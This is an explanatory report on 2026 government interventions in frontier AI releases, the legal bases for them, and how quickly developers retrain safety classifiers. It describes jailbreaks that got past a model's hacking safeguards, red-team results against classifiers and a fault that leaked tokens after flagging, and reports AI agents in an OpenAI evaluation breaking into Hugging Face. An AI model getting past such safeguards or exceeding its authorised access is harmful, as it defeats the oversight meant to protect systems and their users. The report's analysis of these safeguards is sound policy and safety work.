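# Government intervention in frontier AI releases and the speed of safety fixes

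## Releases, safeguards and the three claims at issue

In 2026 the United States government began to intervene in when, and to whom, developers release frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest capability available at a given time. On 12 June it applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the AI company Anthropic had launched three days earlier, after officials learned of a way around Fable 5's protections against use in hacking. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user and did not restore Fable 5 until 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

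A government intervention in a release is any binding order or informal request that changes when a model becomes available or who can use it. Three claims are at issue: that governments now control when models are released, that regulation lags behind capability, and that developers can now retrain safety systems in days instead of months.

### What would count for and against each claim

Government control over timing would be evident if a developer was ready to release a model, officials objected, and the developer held it back until they agreed. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) offers some support, reporting that the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI both got the government's go-ahead before wide release. (Fable 5 had already been on general sale for three days when the order came, so the go-ahead preceded its return rather than its launch.) A request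 is weaker evidence than an order. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) said the company was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and did not want such a process to become the long-term default. Delays that developers choose themselves count against the claim. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to build new protections, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

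Regulation lags if a capability reaches the market before anyone has settled the rule that should govern it. The dates here do not fully support either side. An executive order of 2 June, a week before Fable 5 went on sale, set up voluntary review for models that the government designates through classified tests of hacking ability. According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*, the order asks developers for access up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. A framework therefore existed on paper, but on 26 June OpenAI was still working with the administration on how it would operate. Four days later, Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a weakness in a model's safeguards.

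The claim about retraining requires dated evidence that a developer deployed a changed safeguard within days of learning of a flaw, and that comparable work used to take months. Evidence that the fix took weeks would count against the claim. So would a quick fix that stops only the reported attack, or one that works by blocking large numbers of harmless requests.

### From internal use to general availability

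A frontier model usually reaches the public in stages. The company's staff first use it for their own work and try to break its safeguards. Anthropic said in its launch announcement for Mythos 5 that its protein designers had already used the model to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold.

Early testers get access next. Some are customers who try the model on their own tasks. For example, the payments company Stripe had Fable 5 rework a codebase of 50 million lines. Others are specialists who look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Four private testing organisations had access to GPT-5.6 from 3 June and tested it for more than a month.

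Then the developer opens the model to selected partners. Anthropic does this through Project Glasswing, a programme for cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software. OpenAI gave its partners GPT-5.6 through its programming interface and its coding tool, Codex. The 30-day government review belongs just before partner access. General availability, when anyone can sign up, comes last.

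One model can be at two of these stages at once. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic sold the heavily safeguarded version to everyone and restricted the other to Glasswing partners. A release date therefore applies only to a particular set of safeguards and group of users, and an intervention can change either.

### The layers of protection

Both companies protect a model with several safeguards, so that an attacker who gets past one still has to get past the others.

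In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests. Improving this safeguard in every respect at once is hard, as figures from OpenAI's final system card for GPT-5.6 show (a system card is a developer's published report on a model's capabilities, risks and safeguards). The flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, responded safely to the most severe class of biology prompts 94.3% of the time, slightly down from 95.8% for GPT-5.5. It avoided needless refusals on harmless biology prompts 98.9% of the time, up from 91.7%. OpenAI keeps refusal training separate from the training of its other safeguards so that they are less likely to share weaknesses.

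Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that run alongside the main model and block requests or outputs they classify as dangerous. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers sent flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to detect whether a conversation touches on biology or hacking. Conversations that do go to a slower reasoning model, which blocks high-risk answers. Two of the three GPT-5.6 models also have activation classifiers, which read the model's internal state as it writes. If one fires, the text stops streaming to the user until a separate check clears it. On OpenAI's deliberately difficult test set, the tiered system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases.

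Account monitoring searches many conversations for patterns that no single message would reveal. A user who keeps trying to chain software exploits together may get closer monitoring, tighter blocking or a ban. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to spot attacks spread over many requests.

Access limits determine who gets which version of a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a scheme in which vetted defenders get fewer classifier refusals when they analyse malware or test patches, but plainly malicious work is still blocked.

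These layers differ a good deal in what it takes to change them.

| Safeguard | What a change requires | Retrain the main model? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | New examples and a further training run on the main model | Yes |
| Trained classifier | New examples and a training run on a smaller model | No |
| Monitor that reads a written policy | An edited policy | No |
| Blocking threshold | A new setting | No |
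| Account monitoring | New rules for review and enforcement | No |
| Access limits | A new list of eligible users | No |

The written-policy row refers to models that read the developer's policy each time they judge a message, such as those in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*. A conventional classifier learns its rules in training, whereas the developer can change these models' rules by revising the text, without another training run. OpenAI describes the reasoning model that guards GPT-5.6 as similar. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) also describes a narrower use of the same idea. The company trained GPT-5.6 to follow a supplied policy on when to ask the user before a risky action, and it counts rapid updates among the benefits.

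Activation classifiers are a partial exception to the division in the table. A developer can retrain one without changing the main model, but OpenAI has to train and tune new classifiers for each model because internal patterns differ between models.

### How a developer retrains a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) sets out the method whose outline Anthropic still follows. The method begins with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should allow and block. For chemical weapons, permitted content includes explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications, while blocked content includes how to acquire or purify restricted chemicals. The list of permitted content matters as much as the list of blocked content because it limits how often the classifier blocks innocent questions.

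A language model without refusal training then writes example requests and answers for every category, and a second model filters out any accidental refusals. The developers expand this set by translating the examples, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and they also have a model invent new attacks. Much of the effort can go into harmless text that resembles harmful text. Of the roughly 1.26 million training and test records used for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly available classifier, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to the boundary of a rule, and 17% are ordinary harmless requests.

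To train a classifier, developers adjust an existing language model, often a small one, on these labelled examples. The output classifier learns to estimate, after each word or word fragment, whether the whole answer will be harmful, so it can stop the answer partway.

The trained classifier produces a score, and the developer must choose a threshold, the score at which it blocks. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives (harmless requests that a safeguard blocks). One limit was that the guarded system's refusal rate on a public collection of multi-turn chatbot conversations could be at most half a percentage point higher than an unguarded system's.

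Testing has to cover both missed attacks and false positives. For missed attacks, the team used 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with techniques absent from the training data. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%. For false positives, the team ran 5,000 real conversations from Anthropic's chat service through the system. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, though the rise was more noticeable on chemistry questions. But a fixed test set is weak evidence about attackers who adapt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had people attack a classifier system of that generation again. The attackers found four jailbreaks that each drew substantial answers to all eight forbidden test questions, taking 27 hours on average to find one.

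A safeguard can fail in deployment even when its classifier works. In the 2025 trials, a fault in the surrounding software let testers receive up to 128 more tokens (words or word fragments) after the classifier had flagged an answer. One precaution is to run a new classifier on live traffic without letting it block anything. Cunningham and colleagues did this, and their classifier flagged 0.05% of the traffic.

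Anthropic went through most of this sequence in the summer of 2026 to narrow a classifier that had kept Fable 5 from answering almost any biology question. Staff rewrote the constitution, took comments from internal and external experts, developed new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous material. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the work took "several weeks" and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. That timeline fits poorly with the claim that fixes take days, although Anthropic was loosening a safeguard it had knowingly made too broad and had no reported attack to stop.

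### The price of a stricter threshold

Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 attacks and 100,000 harmless requests a score from 0 to 1, and blocks everything above a chosen score. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Block above | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 85 | 15 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 5 | 2,000 |

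Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 catches 15 more attacks but blocks 350 more harmless requests, about 23 for each extra attack caught. Lowering it again to 0.5 blocks 160 more harmless requests for each extra attack caught. At 0.5, fewer than one in twenty blocked requests is an attack, because harmless requests far outnumber attacks.

Developers deliberately block some harmless requests as a precaution. Anthropic calls the probably innocent requests that its classifiers block a "safety margin", and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A narrow jailbreak, which unlocks a single behaviour, may therefore unlock only requests within the margin.

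Retraining a classifier can reduce both missed attacks and false positives, whereas moving its threshold reduces one at the expense of the other. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues first gave to human attackers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Under the same rules, a classifier built with their later methods had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% and let fewer of the sampled attacks through, although those attacks had been aimed at the prototype, which favors the newer classifier in the comparison. Moving a threshold takes no training, so a developer in a hurry can always produce a fast "fix" by blocking more. Any record of a quick repair should therefore include its false-positive figures. Anthropic's June repair to Fable 5 stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests than before.

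### Fix time, verification time and decision time

Fix time is the time between a developer learning of a flaw and deploying a changed safeguard. Verification time is how long testers need to judge whether the change works. Decision time is how long officials take to allow a model to be released or re-released. The claim about days concerns only fix time, and a company could retrain a classifier over a weekend but still wait a month for permission to use it.

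A short fix time may also be due more to staffing than to method. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving people from other teams.

Fixing and verifying safeguards often overlap. OpenAI repaired GPT-5.6's safeguards while outside testers were still attacking them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, took part in several rounds of this testing. In every round, it found universal jailbreaks for hacking, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each one before launch. UK AISI still expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks, so fixing a specific jailbreak quickly did not establish whether the safeguard as a whole was sound.

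The export-control order in the Fable 5 case lasted 18 days. During that time, Anthropic reviewed the reported attack and trained the new classifier, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that tests AI models, examined both the old and new safeguards. The Miami Herald quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to "analyze and approve" the model. Anthropic's account gives the dates of the order and its lifting but not when the classifier was ready, so the 18 days cannot be used to measure how long the fix took.

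## What the law lets governments do about a release

The power officials hold determines whether a developer has to wait for them, and for how long. Binding power comes from a statute or regulation, and a company that defies it faces a penalty. Informal power is a request backed by whatever the company expects to happen if it refuses. The federal rules the United States wrote specifically for frontier models in 2026 are informal. The government based its binding order against Anthropic on export control law, which Congress had written for other purposes.

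### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is mostly about defending government computers and critical infrastructure. Section 3, which covers releases, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the signals intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build two things.

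The order uses a classified benchmarking process with a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models meet it. Because the tests measure only hacking ability, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order.

The other is the voluntary framework, which includes the review of up to 30 days before partners get access. A developer can also ask whether a model still under development will count as covered, and can work with officials to choose the partners.

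The review may end well before the public gets the model. Suppose a developer plans to open a covered model to partners on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November. If the government uses the whole window, it starts testing on 1 September. This delays the release by a month if the model was ready that day, but need not cause any delay if the developer is still doing its own testing in September.

A May draft of the order set the period at 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. The final figure is a maximum, and there is no minimum. Section 3 also has no provision for a model that does badly in the tests. Officials can ask the developer to delay the release, but the section gives them no power to require it.

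Clause 3(c) explicitly bars anyone from reading section 3 as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only what officials can derive from section 3, and section 5 expressly preserves any power they hold under other laws. Section 5 also states that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not rely on clause 3(c) to sue if officials ran a licensing scheme anyway. Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic using a power it held under another law.

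The NSA's role has drawn criticism. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that secret criteria may leave developers unable to tell in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that the public cannot comment on them as it can on ordinary federal standards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do the assessments while the agencies keep the final decision. It concedes that adding an assessor would take more time, but considers the delay manageable because these centres already have the contracts, staff and secure buildings.

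### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their deadline, at least officially. On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete but would not describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order makes the tests and the threshold secret but does not classify the framework itself, so policymakers had expected to read it. On 4 August officials took a group of companies through the document. Three people familiar with the discussions said only companies in the process would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

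According to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the review covers only closed models. Advisers to the president told the companies that the government would not, for now, ask for voluntary tests of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, according to the same report, which is hard to reconcile with the official's use of the word "complete". The national cyber director, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary shared the work, with no single department in charge.

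The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published on the later date, lists what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to UK AISI, which depends on developers being free to share their models with it.

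Government test results have also become harder to see. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. All this makes decision time very hard to measure, because outsiders can't see when the government received a model, when its tests ended or what it asked for unless the developer publishes those details.

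The commitment the administration announced in the autumn was weaker than the framework. After a meeting with Trump at the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which covers internal controls, independent audits and a board-level committee to review progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the president called it "morally binding". Nobody announced any means of enforcing it.

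### Pressure behind the voluntary review

Some critics think the word "voluntary" stopped being accurate in June. Commerce's export order forced Anthropic's models off the market on 12 June, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Citing this sequence, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order was an implicit threat to every later model. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, called the arrangement a "soft compliance system" in 高's report. She said that once the White House decides a model is a security risk, the company has no room to refuse.

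The weak point in the Center's argument is that it infers OpenAI's motive from the dates. A company might also agree to a short limited launch because it wants good relations with a large customer or shares the concern about hacking. A refusal would test whether the review is voluntary, but the Center cites none. Even so, officials do not have to state a threat that a company can work out for itself. Ropes & Gray had warned of a milder form of this pressure before the export order. It said that when most of an industry joins a voluntary scheme, the scheme tends to become the standard by which everyone judges the companies that stay out.

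The Center accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but it objects to a president doing so in secret and without court review. For example, because the trusted-partner list has no public criteria, the White House could give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other. A commentary in War on the Rocks also calls for a formal system, but its concern is that unpredictable pauses will push customers towards Chinese models. It proposes the kind of standing review body that clause 3(c) disclaims.

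### Export controls on a hosted model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company exports sensitive goods, software or technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. BIS can use an "is informed" letter to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to named Chinese buyers, and has often followed them with a public rule.

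The letter to Anthropic was of this type but far broader, because its licence requirement covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those working for Anthropic in the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the letter as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

Commerce cited two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

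Someone who uses Fable 5 never receives a copy of it. The model's weights, the numerical parameters it learned in training, stay on servers that are typically in the United States. As Tech Policy Press observed, only access to a capability crosses the border. The order is lawful only if that access counts as an export.

The export regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. For this rule to apply when a Canadian in New York types a question into Fable 5, the model must count as "technology" and answering the question must "release" it. Lawyers have disputed both points.

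The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown notes that the letter never identifies which items the two models are necessary for. The nearest precedent, a Biden administration rule from January 2025, would have controlled model weights rather than models, and the Trump administration declined to enforce it.

The objections to the second step are stronger. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, applies this to a user who sends a prompt and gets back an answer without seeing weights, architecture or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS also treated remote use of cloud software as not an export, and companies have relied on those opinions since. Congress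 is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would authorise BIS to regulate remote access and would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that authority.

Commerce could respond by pointing to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this, and if enough answers amount to a copy, access begins to look like a transfer. The Harvard essay counters with an analogy to ordinary software. A determined engineer can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the regulations exclude finished programs from the definition of a deemed export. On this reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a controlled release.

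The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another route: treating each answer as controlled technology if someone needs the information in it to make a controlled item. That would remove the problem of showing a release, since the user plainly receives the answer. Another article in Just Security notes that outputs have received much less attention than weights, though an adversary can get useful information from outputs alone. Commerce would have trouble relying on Rozenshtein's theory because its letter imposed the licence requirement on the models and did not mention particular outputs.

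The letter's scope is a separate problem, because the military-intelligence rule concerns a defined set of countries, while the order applied to every foreign national, including citizens of close allies. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give Commerce a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but says a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds is unprecedented.

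Other statutes would not clearly have worked better. Treasury sanctions already cover some cloud services to Russia, but the law behind them, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model and its answers. BIS could instead publish a general control with technical thresholds that apply to all developers. Mayer Brown suggests using an existing holding category for this. With a public rule, unlike a private letter, companies would know before launch whether their models were covered.

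In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) judged the legal authority for the order plausible and the facts murky. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The company dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. The power therefore remains untested in court. In practice this favours the government, because a developer has to comply with an order before contesting it, and an order that lasts 18 days can end before any judge rules on it.

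Whether an order works depends on physical control of the model as much as on legal authority. Anthropic could obey within hours because people reach the model through a service it runs. In *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*, Forrest (2026) warns that orders issued after a release will not always work, particularly against open models. A company cannot switch off weights that people have already downloaded.

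### What California and New York can do

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, as well as a report on each new frontier model by the day they deploy it. They have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The Act does not let state officials hold a model back. A developer must finish its report before launch, but it controls how long that takes.

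New York came closer to giving its government the power to delay a release. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, and those amendments removed the ban. The amended Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours but imposes no waiting period before a release.

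### The European Union, China and the United Kingdom

The European Union can act without a developer's consent. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model using the developer's programming interface or the source code. Under Article 93 it can require the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw the model from the market. Article 101 sets the fine for refusing at up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

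However, the Act does not require approval before launch. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the test for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. It can then put the model on sale without waiting for a reply. The Commission's main power over availability therefore applies after launch, at the end of a process that may include requests for information, an evaluation and a formal dialogue with the company, whereas the Commerce Department needed only a letter.

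China reviews some generative AI services before launch. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, it must do both before opening the service to the public.

The assessment has numerical pass marks. The 2024 technical standard TC260-003 requires a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. When testers draw a sample from each bank, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Much of the forbidden material is political, so a pass is little evidence of how a model handles requests about hacking or biological weapons. But because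 the standard also limits refusals of acceptable questions, a developer cannot pass simply by blocking more. None of the American rules has a published equivalent.

UK AISI tests models by agreement with their developers. No statute lets it demand access to a model or postpone a launch. It can influence a release only through its findings, as it did with GPT-5.6.

### Harm before release

Most government powers over frontier models take effect only when a developer offers a model to someone outside the company. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A rule about when customers may use a model would not have prevented this, because the harm came from the test itself.

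| Rule | What triggers it | What officials can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | A planned release to trusted partners | Test the model, if the developer agrees |
| US export control letter | Access by a foreign national, including staff | Grant or refuse a licence |
| California's SB 53 | Deployment, a serious incident or risk from internal use | Receive reports and seek fines |
| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the EU market | Evaluate it, restrict its availability, fine the provider |
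| China's Interim Measures | Offering a service to the public | Keep the service from opening |
| UK testing agreements | The developer's consent | Test and advise |

The export control letter applied within Anthropic because it covered foreign employees. But it restricted access by nationality, not by what people were doing with the model. An American engineer could have kept running a dangerous experiment while a Canadian colleague could not have used the model to check it.

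California's law deals with internal use more directly. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, normally every three months. A quarterly summary is far too slow to stop a break-in that unfolds over days. The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argue this exclusion puts the summer's tests beyond the Commission's reach.

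Ordinary law still applies, but mostly after the damage is done. Section 4 of the executive order tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Ropes & Gray advised companies to check whether their own agents might exceed their authorised access and make them liable under federal hacking law. Duball reported that OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in under a California computer-crime statute. A company that expects to pay for such accidents has a reason to contain its tests better, but a lawsuit cannot give officials the right to inspect a test beforehand.

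Several groups have asked for that right. On 16 September, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asks for mandatory, independent examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI called for mandatory incident reports, a power to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into what companies run internally. The AI Now Institute has circulated a related criticism that the White House framework, which reviews models before they become public, may miss harmful capabilities that companies are still building or testing.

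### Bills and proposed waiting periods

Congress has drafted AI legislation but has not passed any. In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By August there were also a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center for American Progress described as early attempts.

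A Senate draft in September went further on timing. Negotiators wanted to let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The coalition that wrote to the Senate two days later also wanted binding federal standards, but opposed trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

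The companies disagree too, as 高 described their positions in August. OpenAI wanted a single national standard in place of state laws. Anthropic favoured mandatory testing and a government power to block high-risk models, and opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed something equally strong. Google proposed an industry-backed body under federal supervision to verify voluntary audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which defend open-weight models, resisted early restrictions on models themselves.

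Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the bipartisan talks had stalled by 29 September, and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November election. A Republican objection then blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, who promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Trump still opposed federal legislation at the end of September.

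In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the most detailed proposal for a waiting period, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The proposal would let the government block a training run it judged too risky. A developer with a much stronger new model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using that model to help build the next one. Outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories. Amodei does not support a general pause.

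Amodei's waiting period differs from the executive order's in what it delays as well as in length. The order's 30 days come before a release to partners, while Amodei's period would come before a use that may take place entirely inside the company. In principle, a developer could be allowed to sell a model while still barred from using it for AI research. The plan would therefore cover some internal uses that release rules miss, if evaluators could tell when a model was helping to build its successor. That may be hard in a company where AI already writes much of the code.

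David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes to suit itself. Mandatory assessments and resident evaluators would burden Anthropic less than a small competitor, and a company near the front loses little if its closest rivals must also wait. But binding rules also have support beyond the large developers. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September wanted government to set the standards because it did not trust AI companies to do so. Its support does not show that Amodei's version would be fair to smaller firms, which would depend on the threshold for a "much stronger" model and on who sets it. Critics attack the NSA's role under the executive order on the same point.

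## The theory: why rules trail capability and what a delay does to safety work

The belief that law lags behind technology is older than frontier AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known version in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early in a technology's life, people can still change its course but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, link the difficulty of late control to entrenchment, in which a technology becomes harder to change as it matures. For example, before a frontier model's launch, only the developer and a few testers know what it can do. A year later its dangers may be obvious, but thousands of companies may have built products on it.

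The "pacing problem" is the claim that law changes more slowly than technology. Larry Downes wrote in 2009 that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally" (quoted in The Bridge, 2018). In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), the legal scholar Gary Marchant added that legal institutions were, if anything, slowing down. He expected some problems to fall under outdated rules and others under none.

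*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), which contains Marchant's chapter, gives an example from air pollution. Congress tied its clean-up requirements to a particular ozone standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. After an update, enforcing the original requirements as written would have been absurd.

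Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem call for different remedies, though people often treat them as the same problem. If Congress could pass a law overnight, there would be no pacing problem, but legislators might still not know what to put in the law.

Late regulation can still work, even if both arguments are right. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews forty years of environmental and safety rules and finds that control often comes late and then catches up. Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the road before they began to reduce the pollution. Civil aviation and nuclear power did better than Collingridge's argument would predict. Regulators had a poor understanding of the rarest failures in both industries, but a small number of competent organisations ran the systems and could build in several layers of protection.

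Frontier models resemble aviation in one respect, since a few companies run most of them on their own servers. However, the article lists artificial intelligence among the technologies that are hardest to control, because the name covers many activities with different risks and a rule can easily apply to the wrong one. Rules that catch up late succeed, according to the article, only if the damage in the meantime is reversible. A late rule on exhaust fumes can still clean the air, but regulating AI after a pathogen has been released cannot undo the release.

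### The EU AI Act beside METR's time horizons

The European Union's AI Act has a long enough public timetable to put dates on the lag.

| Date | Step | Months after the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests technical standards for high-risk systems | 25 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final text | 39 |
| February 2025 | The first bans on particular uses apply | 46 |
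| August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models apply | 52 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 64 |
| December 2027 | Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems apply, after a postponement | 80 |
| August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI inside regulated products apply, after a postponement | 88 |

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by how risky their uses were. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026. This history supports both sides, because the draft went out of date before it became law, but the slow process gave legislators time to fix it. If they had passed the original text in 2021, the Commission would have had no such chapter to enforce in 2026.

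A common measure of capability growth is the time horizon that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculates from software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model completes half the time. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Even at 210 days, horizons would have doubled about nine times between the Act's proposal and its enforcement against general-purpose models, roughly a 500-fold increase.

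The gap is also large over a shorter period. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the month the duties on general-purpose models began to apply. METR estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). By March 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The longest horizon had grown about fivefold in seven months, and the Commission's enforcement powers would not begin for another five months.

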